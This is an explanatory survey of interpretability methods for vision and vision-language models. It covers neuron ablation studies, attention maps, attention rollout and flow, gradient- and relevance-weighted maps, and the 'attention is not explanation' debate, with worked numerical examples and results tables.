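Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether neurons that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 2 on dogs and 0.5 on everything else scores 0.6.

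Morcos and colleagues set neurons to zero one at a time and measured the damage as the increase in the network's overall error on test images. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons, including with activation maximisation, may be misleading.

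In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test and also measured the damage to each class. In one example, they removed a channel for beds from a version of AlexNet that sorts photos into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the overall average by 0.06 points. Selectivity still predicted overall damage poorly, but it predicted the damage to the class most affected by removing a neuron well.

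### Removing the units for one scene class

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to groups of channels in VGG-16, a convolutional network they had trained on the same 365 classes. For each class, they set each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer to zero in turn and ranked the channels by how much this hurt classification of that class. They used training images for the ranking and separate images to measure the effect of removing groups, so the results are not just due to picking channels that ranked high by chance.

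The four most important channels for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The test was to distinguish ski resorts from all other scenes, with chance at 50 per cent:

| Channels set to zero | Ski resort accuracy (%) | Accuracy over all classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

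The pattern held for other classes. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, who averaged the damage over all classes and so could not have seen a loss confined to ski resorts. The two studies also selected neurons differently. Morcos and colleagues asked whether selectivity for a class predicts importance, whereas Bau and colleagues looked directly for the channels whose removal did the most damage. A snow detector can be essential for recognizing ski resorts without being very selective for them, because it also responds to other snowy scenes. The channels that best matched a human concept tended to be important for many classes.

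Neither study shows that a network has to develop selective neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a later experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. They found that networks do not need to learn selectivity and that learning it can make them worse.

### Tracing CLIP neurons to the output

Ablation measures how much a neuron matters but not how its activation reaches the output. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced one indirect route, in which information passes from an MLP neuron into the patch tokens and later attention heads carry it to the classification token. Most of the useful information takes this route, while the neurons' direct contribution to the final image vector is nearly constant across images.

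For one neuron, one token and one later head, the contribution to the final image vector is

(activation at the token × attention weight on the token) × fixed vector

The fixed vector depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every image. It shows what the neuron's output becomes after passing through that head and CLIP's final projection. If a neuron has an activation of 2 at a patch and the head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.3, the head adds 0.6 times the fixed vector. The sum of these contributions over all tokens and later heads is the neuron's second-order effect.

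Gandelsman and colleagues compared this with ordinary ablation on the neurons of layer 9 in a 12-layer CLIP model. When they replaced all the neurons' activations with their averages, the model still classified 52.3 per cent of ImageNet photos correctly. Replacing only the second-order effects with their averages reduced accuracy to 29.6 per cent. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for the missing neurons. Ordinary ablation therefore measures how well the network performs without the layer's neurons, while ablating the second-order effects measures the information that normally travels along that route.

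Each neuron had a substantial second-order effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images. The effect pointed in roughly the same direction each time, so Gandelsman and colleagues could describe it with words that have similar CLIP vectors. One neuron's words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". They tested the descriptions by generating images that combined an object with unrelated things linked to the wrong class. For dogs and deer, an average of 22.7 images out of 100 fooled CLIP, compared with 6.3 when they derived the words from ordinary ablation and 0.3 when they used random neurons. For the four other pairs of classes, only 5 to 8 per cent of images fooled CLIP. The method also does not measure a neuron's influence on later neurons or on the attention weights.

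### Selecting neurons in vision-language models

*From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) also uses attention heads to find important neurons, but in the language-model part of a vision-language model. Its method, HONES, first replaces the output of each head with the average of the other heads in its layer and keeps the heads whose replacement most reduces performance on a task. It then calculates how strongly each MLP neuron pushes the output towards the correct answer by comparing the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream with the vectors for the words in the answer. Finally, it disables the chosen heads one at a time and gives the highest scores to the neurons whose push towards the answer weakens most.

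Wang and colleagues switched off the top 1 per cent of neurons in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, another vision-language model. The table shows the average relative loss of performance on four tasks: answering questions, reading text, writing captions and matching images to text.

| Neurons switched off | Loss in LLaVA-1.5 (%) | Loss in Qwen2.5-VL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by HONES | 18.38 | 21.91 |
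| Highest average activation | 8.89 | 12.02 |
| HONES without the attention heads | 5.33 | 8.21 |
| Random | 1.21 | 1.97 |

As in the smile example, how strongly a neuron activates is a poor guide to its importance. On question answering, HONES also outperformed a gradient-based method, with a loss of 27.3 per cent in LLaVA-1.5 compared with 20.8 per cent for the gradient-based method. Wang and colleagues then learned a scaling factor for some of the selected neurons, without changing the model's weights. This raised LLaVA's question-answering accuracy from 65.2 to 67.3 per cent, while scaling random neurons had almost no effect.

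One per cent of LLaVA's MLP neurons is still about 3,500 neurons, so the result is far from explaining a single answer. The selected neurons may also be important for reasons unrelated to the task. Disabling neurons shared between tasks generally did more damage than disabling those specific to one task, as would be expected if some of the shared neurons support the model's general ability to produce text.

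*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2025) describes an extreme case of this, in which setting just four neurons to zero in LLaVA's language model made it produce meaningless or empty output for any input, with or without an image. Measured by ablation, these neurons would seem essential to every decision, though they explain none of them. Researchers who use neuron ablation for other purposes, such as studying artefacts in attention maps or the reliability of answers, also need to rule out such general damage. Testing the ablated model on unrelated tasks is a better control than removing random neurons.

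### Redundancy and combined effects

A neuron can also seem unimportant because another one detects the same feature. Suppose two channels detect the tag, each with an activation of 0.8, and the score includes the term 3 · max(h₂, h₃). Removing either channel changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 2.4. If the term were 3 · min(h₂, h₃) instead, removing either or both would lower the score by 2.4. The individual effects add up to 0 in the first case and 4.8 in the second, although the combined effect is 2.4 in both.

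In real models, changing one part at a time can miss an effect that many parts share. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that redundancy may explain why studies that removed single neurons and studies that removed groups reached different conclusions about selectivity. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), patching any single attention head in the vision encoder restored little of a vision-language model's answer about spatial relations, while patching the encoder's entire output restored 98 to 100 per cent. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied images that conflict with what a model expects and found that patching had to cover the whole sequence of tokens. Patching the whole sequence changed 60 to 84 per cent of answers, while patching only the text tokens changed at most 2 per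 cent.

Removing neurons in groups helps measure their contribution, but a network with thousands of neurons has too many combinations to test. Zhou and colleagues' 2018 study used a greedy search, which repeatedly removes the channel whose removal most reduces a class's accuracy. Removing five channels this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. A greedy search can still miss a redundant pair, because removing either member alone has no effect.

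### Unusual internal states

Replacing an activation can put the network into a state that no real image produces, much as a grey box makes a photo unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when each neuron's value is normal on its own. Suppose that, for real images, the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), and two photos give (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first photo into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

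Intervening on a neuron can produce activations that differ from those real images produce. The difference is harmless if it does not affect the later layers. But it can also activate pathways that real images never activate, and these may produce exactly the output the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods produce unnatural activations, though they stress that this alone does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

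Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between deleting a component's information and inserting misleading information. To reduce the second effect, they replace the component with whichever constant damages performance least. They tested this on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2, a small language model. For the median component, this did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value, not from the loss of information.

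Zero is not always the worse choice, however. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing channels with their averages did more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero. This is probably because these networks set negative activations to zero, so zero is a common value for a channel whose feature is absent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no general reason to expect zero to be neutral, and repeats its main experiments on language models with mean ablation as a check.

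## How attention maps are computed

A vision transformer computes attention weights whenever it processes an image, so a developer only has to save and plot them to make an attention map. This needs no extra runs of the network, whereas ablation needs at least one for every neuron or group of neurons tested. The resulting map depends on several choices, and some of the newest methods plot gradients instead of attention weights.

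### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, and values are the content that the head moves between tokens. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, write the calculation as

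A = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d)
O = A · V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one token per row, and d is the length of a query. Row i of the matrix A holds the weights that token i gives to every token, including itself. Row i of O is the head's output for that token.

Suppose d = 4 and the classification token's query has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the keys of three tokens. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises e to each of these numbers, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their sum to get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the results. The weights in a row always sum to 1, even if none of the tokens contains anything useful.

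The 12-layer model with 197 tokens has 144 heads, so it produces 144 matrices of 197 × 197 weights for every image.

### From one row to a heat map

To make the usual heat map from the classification token's row, the software removes the token's weight on itself and arranges the other 196 weights in a 14 × 14 grid. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the photo, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. Each weight covers 256 pixels of a 224 × 224 photo, so the smooth outlines in a published map come from the interpolation, not the model.

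The developer also has to choose a layer and a head, or a way of combining them. Averaging the heads is common but can hide a strong signal from one head. Suppose one of 12 heads gives 0.60 of its weight to the copyright tag and none to the mouth, while each of the other 11 gives 0.06 to the mouth and none to the tag. The average is 0.050 for the tag and 0.055 for the mouth, so the mouth looks slightly brighter. Using the highest value from any head instead would make the tag ten times as bright as the mouth.

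The colour scale also affects how an attention map looks. Plotting software often rescales the weights so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A nearly uniform map with weights between 0.0050 and 0.0052 can therefore show as much contrast as one with weights between 0 and 0.5.

### Reading the map in a vision-language model

The language part of a vision-language model usually has no classification token. Its input is one sequence, typically the visual tokens, the prompt and then the answer so far. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model computes the next word from the last token's final vector, so the map for that word comes from the last row of the attention matrix. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) describes how to select the entries for the visual tokens and arrange them in the shape of the image. In LLaVA-1.5, this gives a 24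 × 24 map for each of 1,024 heads, and a new set of maps for every word.

The visual entries in a row don't sum to 1, because text tokens receive the rest of the weight. After rescaling, a map from a head that gives 5 per cent of its weight to the image can look identical to one from a head that gives it 95 per cent. The beginning-of-sequence token often receives a large share of the weight. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) follows a common practice of setting that token's weight to zero before plotting.

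The choice of heads strongly affects the map. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that a few heads are enough to locate an object named in the text. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) shows example images in which the average map over all heads concentrated on the right object, as did the map from only 20 selected heads. When the researchers left those 20 out, the concentration largely disappeared. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that different phrases about the same image depend on different heads, so no fixed selection suits every word.

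These maps show which visual tokens the language model draws on. The vision encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives the tokens, so a visual token may contain information from elsewhere in the image. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore makes a separate map for each visual token in Gemma 3 to show which parts of the image that token's information came from, which requires combining attention across layers.

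### Attention rollout

The same mixing affects image classifiers, so a bright spot at the man's mouth in a last-layer map does not show that the information came from that part of the image.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the information back to the input. They average the heads in each layer and treat each weight as the share of information that one token takes from another. A token also keeps its previous vector in the residual stream, so they mix each matrix half and half with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then multiply the results across all L layers:

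Â = 0.5 · A + 0.5 · I
rollout = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

Suppose a two-layer smile classifier has three tokens: the classification token, a patch with the mouth and a patch with the tag. Each row below lists the weights on these tokens in that order.

| Row | Attention weights | Mixed with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, classification token | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
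| Layer 1, mouth | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 |
| Layer 1, tag | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the matrix product as a sum over paths. Information can pass from a patch to the final classification token through any of the three tokens in between, and each path contributes the product of its weights:

mouth: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.35
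tag: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35

The remaining 0.3 belongs to the classification token's own starting vector, which is the same for every image. The raw map from layer 2 gives the mouth four times as much weight as the tag, but the rollout map gives them equal weight because the classification token had already taken content from the tag in layer 1, and a quarter of the mouth token's content also came from the tag.

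Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. The correlation for raw weights varied widely between layers. It was 0.69 in the first layer and −0.11 in the third. On a larger model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, they compared both methods with gradients. Rollout had a correlation of 0.13, barely better than the 0.09 for raw weights.

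### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. The score of a patch is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final classification token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the example gives

mouth: min(0.5, 0.1) + min(0.4, 0.75) + min(0.1, 0) = 0.5
tag: min(0.5, 0.3) + min(0.4, 0.25) + min(0.1, 1) = 0.65

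The same weights therefore give the mouth the higher score in the raw map, both patches equal scores in the rollout map, and the tag the higher score in the flow map. In the verb test, flow did about as well as rollout in the last layer and better in the middle ones. But the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. Doubling the number of patches makes flow take about 16 times as much computation, which is why Chefer and colleagues left it out of their experiments.

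### What rollout assumes

Rollout would measure information flow correctly if each layer only averaged its input tokens in the stated proportions. But real layers also transform the values, and their MLP blocks change each token in ways that the attention matrices don't record. Rollout also assumes that all heads are equally important, because it averages them, and that attention and the residual stream contribute equally. If the residual stream contributed 80 per cent in the example, the mouth would score 0.176 and the tag 0.152. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* calls rollout empirically motivated but not theoretically justified.

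Abnar and Zuidema warn that in language models whose tokens can draw only on earlier ones, rollout is biased towards the start of the sequence unless the software corrects for this. Vision-language models often place the image at the start, so an uncorrected rollout may overstate the image's role.

Rollout also gives the same map for every class, because its formula doesn't use the class scores, which the classification head computes after the last attention layer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes the map as an estimate of what reaches the classification token, regardless of which class scores highest. For the smile classifier, the maps for "smiling" and "not smiling" would be identical. If a photo contained a dog and a cat, rollout could not separate the evidence for the two.

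Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested rollout on 1,000 ImageNet photos. The brightest point of the map fell inside a box around the object in 64 per cent of photos, compared with 61 per cent for random points. Rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods under small changes to the image, although a map that never changed would also be perfectly stable. The researchers could apply rollout to only one of their seven transformers, because the other six have no classification token.

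### Weighting attention by gradients and relevance

Chefer and colleagues made the maps class-specific using two quantities, both computed backwards from the score of a chosen class. The gradient ∇A measures how much the class score would rise if an attention weight rose slightly. The relevance R measures how much of the score each attention weight accounts for. To compute R, the method gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions. For example, if two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a unit, they receive two thirds and one third of its relevance. Extra rules for the residual stream and matrix products keep the total relevance constant.

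The method multiplies the gradient and the relevance entry by entry, sets negative results to zero, averages over the heads and then combines the layers as rollout does:

Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺
map = classification token's row of Ā_L · … · Ā₂ · Ā₁

Suppose that, in one head, the classification token's weights on the mouth and the tag have relevances of 0.3 and 0.2. If their gradients for "smiling" are −0.5 and 2, the products are −0.15 and 0.4, and only the tag remains because its product is positive. For "not smiling", the gradients might have the opposite signs. Only the mouth would then remain if the relevances stayed the same, though in a real model they would change too.

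Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on a 12-layer vision transformer by masking the pixels of ImageNet photos in order of their scores. The first two columns below show average accuracy as the masked share rose from 10 to 90 per cent. A faithful map should have a low first figure and a high second one. The last column shows how well the maps overlap with outlines of the objects.

| Method | Highest first (%) | Lowest first (%) | Overlap with object (%) |
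|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Gradients and relevance | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

The largest improvement over rollout is in overlap, which mainly measures plausibility. The two masking tests, which come closer to measuring faithfulness, improve by about 3 points and 1 point. Using only the last layer, without multiplying across layers, gave 18.01 and 52.43 per cent on these tests, so most of the advantage over raw attention comes from the gradients and relevance.

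The method became a standard point of comparison. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), Chefer and colleagues later extended it to models that combine images and text.

### New weights for heads, patches and layers

Most methods from 2025 and 2026 keep the basic structure of rollout but replace one of its assumptions. *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) replaces the assumption that all heads are equal. Before rollout, it adds up the sizes of each head's gradients for the predicted class and gives heads with larger totals more weight. On small photos in 200 classes, showing the model only the highlighted parts reduced its confidence by an average of 22.1 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for ordinary rollout. The deletion score is the model's average confidence, in per cent, as the software removes pixels from highest-scoring to lowest, so lower is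 better. It fell from 12.17 with ordinary rollout to 10.64 with GMAR.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, run rollout on each head separately and discard weak values. They keep only values above

mean + K · (standard deviation)

computed for that head. Their software sets the values above this threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, then adds up the heads, weighting each by its highest original value. A second version, RFEM-Class, multiplies the attention weights by their gradients first to make the map class-specific.

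Ayyar and colleagues tested both versions on photos of Mexican buildings and on everyday scenes. For the buildings, deletion scores fell from 0.345 for rollout to 0.323 with filtering and 0.282 with RFEM-Class. For the everyday scenes, they barely changed, at 0.324, 0.323 and 0.321. The researchers also compared the attention maps for these scenes with maps of where people pointed a mouse, a substitute for eye tracking, and the correlation rose from 0.550 to 0.603 and 0.676. Filtering therefore made the maps of everyday scenes more plausible, with almost no gain in faithfulness as measured by deletion. Filtering took 0.012 seconds per image, compared with 0.011 for rollout.

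Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, use gradients to decide which patches matter. They first make a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, which combines a layer's features according to their average gradients. They rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and use it as a prior d, with d = 1 for the classification token. In every layer, rollout then uses

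T_ij = Â_ij · d_j / (sum of Â_ik · d_k over all tokens k)

If the mouth had a prior of 0.5 and the tag a prior of 1 in the two-layer example, their rollout scores would change from 0.35 each to 0.18 for the mouth and 0.42 for the tag. The tag's score would be more than twice the mouth's because the priors are applied in both layers.

The table compares this method with others on 800 ImageNet photos and a 12-layer transformer. Insertion reverses deletion: the software adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a higher score is better. Class sensitivity measures how much the map changes for a different class. The last column is the share of the original confidence that remains when the model receives only the top 10 per cent of patches.

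| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Class sensitivity | Confidence kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.397 | 0.654 | 0.000 | 27.3 |
| GMAR | 0.396 | 0.653 | 0.000 | 27.3 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.309 | 0.703 | 0.027 | 43.7 |
| Grad-CAM alone | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.262 | 57.0 |
| Decision-aware propagation | 0.249 | 0.755 | 0.259 | 63.3 |

The new method is far better than rollout, but most of its advantage comes from Grad-CAM, which does almost as well alone. Combining Grad-CAM with attention mainly helps pick a small set of patches that preserves the prediction. On the smallest model, the new method did worse than rollout on both deletion and insertion. GMAR, developed by the same researchers, also lost its earlier gains in this comparison. GMAR's class sensitivity is zero to three decimal places, so weighting whole heads hardly makes the map class-specific.

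*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti et al., 2026) also replaces the fixed split between attention and the residual stream. Its method, GradSkip, multiplies a block's output by its gradient and adds up the absolute values, then repeats this for the block's input using the same gradient. If the totals are 1 and 3, a quarter of the relevance passes through attention and the rest skips the block. GradSkip also gives more weight to heads that have large gradients and concentrate their attention on few patches.

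On 5,000 ImageNet photos, GradSkip's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.45, compared with 0.29 for the method of Chefer and colleagues. MUTEX, which tests masked versions of the image, reached 0.43 but needed more than 14 times as much computation. Including heads with small gradients lowered GradSkip's score to 0.37, and the researchers chose the cut-off using the same ImageNet validation set that supplied the test photos.

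Rankings also differ between studies. AttnLRP, a 2024 method that passes relevance back through the values as well as the attention weights, did best on ImageNet in Ayyar and colleagues' masking test, but Buratti and colleagues found it no better than the 2020 method in their own masking test. Buratti and colleagues also tested whether the brightest point lies on the object. AttnLRP scored 0.48 there, but 0.83 in a similar test by Nishankar and colleagues. Grad-CAM did worse than rollout on all three of the 2020 measures, but much better in the 2026 comparison on 800 photos. Different photos may explain part of this, but researchers also have to adapt Grad-CAM to transformers, and they have used different layers. A gain reported in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that a method is better in general.

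### Maps for single words

Bousselham and colleagues' DEX-AR uses only gradients to make a map for each word of a vision-language model's answer. At every layer, it estimates the word's score from the last token's vector and computes how that score would change with each attention weight. It then weights each head by how much its largest gradient for a visual token exceeds its largest for a text token. If these are 0.5 and 0.2, the head gets a weight of 0.3, and if the text gradient is larger, it gets a weight of zero. A similar comparison determines how much each word contributes to the map for the whole answer, which reduces the influence of words that depend mainly on the preceding text.

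Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, published in November 2026, instead choose heads by estimating how much the word's score would fall if a head could not draw on certain visual tokens. Testing this directly would take a separate calculation for each of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads, so they use the approximation

effect ≈ (sum of A_j · (G_j − Ḡ)) / (1 − sum of A_j)

The sums cover the blocked tokens, G_j is the gradient for the weight A_j, and Ḡ is the average gradient over all tokens, weighted by attention. Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its weight to one visual token with a gradient of 2, and 0.6 to text with a gradient of 0.5. The average gradient is 1.1, so the estimated effect of blocking the visual token is 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.6. This estimate is correct if the score is linear, because blocking the token moves its weight to the text and lowers the head's contribution from 1.1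 to 0.5.

WISH counts only visual tokens that raise the word's score, ranks the heads by effect, and keeps those before the effects level off. For the word "sheep" in one caption, it kept 71 heads. WISH then smooths the kept heads' gradient maps to remove isolated bright spots and combines them with a weighted median. In tests on six models, blocking visual attention in the chosen heads affected the word more than blocking it in heads chosen by five other criteria. This mainly confirms the approximation, since WISH selects heads for this effect. The maps also located objects better than existing methods in most comparisons.

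Both methods plot gradients, so a patch is bright if more attention to it would have made the word more likely, even if the model gave it almost no attention.

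## Why attention weights differ from influence on the output

Suppose one head in the last layer of the smile classifier divides the classification token's attention among three patches, which show a cheek, the copyright tag and the mouth. The third column below shows how far each patch's value vector would move the "smiling" score if the head gave that patch all its weight. Each patch's contribution to the score is that amount multiplied by the patch's actual weight.

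| Patch | Attention weight | Effect at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheek | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Copyright tag | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mouth | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The head raises the score by 0.37 in total. Its attention map would be brightest on the cheek, although the tag contributes nearly six times as much to the score. The mouth lowers the score for "smiling", but attention weights are never negative, so the mouth would appear faintly bright on the map, like any other patch with a small weight.

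*Order in the Court* (2021), which compares explanation methods for text models, mentions a partial remedy that also accounts for the length of the transformed vectors. The tag would then appear brighter if its vector were long. But length doesn't show whether the tag raises or lowers the class score, and a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the score at all.

The contributions also don't show what would happen if a patch were blocked from the head. The weights sum to 1, so blocking the cheek would raise the weight on the tag to 0.67 and the weight on the mouth to 0.33. The head would add 1.00 to the score instead of 0.37. The cheek contributes slightly to "smiling", but blocking it would make "smiling" more likely because the cheek takes weight away from the tag.

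### What happens before and after a head reads a patch

The example leaves out the mixing of information between tokens in earlier layers. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this mixing, but it doesn't take the value vectors into account.

The residual stream also bypasses attention. If earlier layers have already contributed 5 to the "smiling" score, another 0.37 from the head hardly matters, but the head's attention map would look the same if those layers had contributed nothing.

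Later MLP blocks can also transform the information a head adds to the classification token. Suppose an MLP neuron computes max(0, x − 1), where x is the amount of tag information in the token. If one head supplies 0.4 and nothing else contributes, the neuron outputs zero, so this information has no effect through it. If a second head supplies another 0.8, the neuron outputs 0.2, and blocking either head would return it to zero. Neither head's attention map shows the neuron's threshold or its dependence on both heads.

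Finally, the weights can carry information themselves. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) found in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that later parts of a text model can use the pattern of weights as a signal, separately from the content of the highlighted words. They call this a combinatorial shortcut, and it may explain why text models sometimes give high weights to full stops and commas. An image model could similarly attend to a blank patch on the left when the person in a portrait is smiling and to one on the right when they are not. Later layers could tell the two cases apart by the position information in the tokens, although the blank patches contain no evidence of a smile.

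### The case against attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers began debating whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights do explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

The tests of both premises mainly used a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer makes the prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews and medical records, answering questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

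Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the change in the output when they left out one word. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how often two measures put a pair of words in the same order. For film reviews, the τ between attention and gradients was about 0.37, and between attention and leaving words out it was about 0.30. A τ of 0.37 means that the two measures order about 69 per cent of pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On most datasets, gradients and leaving words out agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

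Agreement between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 when the network processed each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suggest that agreement is lower with a recurrent network because it lets every word influence every vector, so the weight on one word's vector may reflect the content of other words. They acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth and that many irrelevant words could add noise to τ, the measure of agreement.

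"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights change a model's prediction. It kept the trained network fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. It also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights on this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

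In the portrait example, weights of 0 on the cheek, 0.457 on the tag and 0.543 on the mouth also raise the score by 0.37, but the map is brightest on the mouth. With three weights and only one score to match, many combinations work, and a long text allows far more.

However, when the network predicted from hospital records that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction, probably because a few words in those records are strong evidence. It is harder to change the weights without affecting the prediction when the evidence is concentrated in one place.

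### Erasing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the attention layer's input vectors, regardless of how earlier layers produced them. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran only the final classification layer. This is the same operation as blocking the cheek in the portrait example.

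*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) mainly tests models that sort reviews and questions into five or ten classes, using a final attention layer over the sentences of each text. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. When it didn't, the two sentences usually had similar weights. But erasing the top sentence changed the predicted class in fewer than 15 per cent of texts. Even when its weight exceeded the random sentence's by 0.4, erasing either one often had nearly the same effect on the output.

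Redundancy may explain part of this, because several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. Serrano and Smith therefore erased sentences or words until the prediction changed, first in order of attention and then in order of the gradient for each attention weight. If a ranking is good, the prediction should change after few erasures. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the texts. Attention did better than a random order, and Serrano and Smith conclude that it is a noisy indicator of importance, not a fail-safe one.

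### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence that attention correlates weakly with other measures. They reject the argument that attention fails as an explanation if different weights can give the same prediction. The network learned to compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, so it may never produce the weights that someone inserts by hand. A prediction can also have several adequate explanations, so finding a second set of weights does not rule out the first as an explanation.

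"Attention is not not Explanation" also argues that the experiments in "Attention is not Explanation" lacked controls, because some of the tasks did not need attention. Giving every word the same weight lowered the network's F1-score for sorting news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights in such a network would have little effect. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the F1-score from 0.775 to 0.706, which makes it a more suitable test.

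Another control measured how much attention varies between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Eight such networks produced similar attention on short film reviews. For records of patients without diabetes, attention varied a lot from the starting weights alone, so finding very different adversarial attention weights for these records is less surprising.

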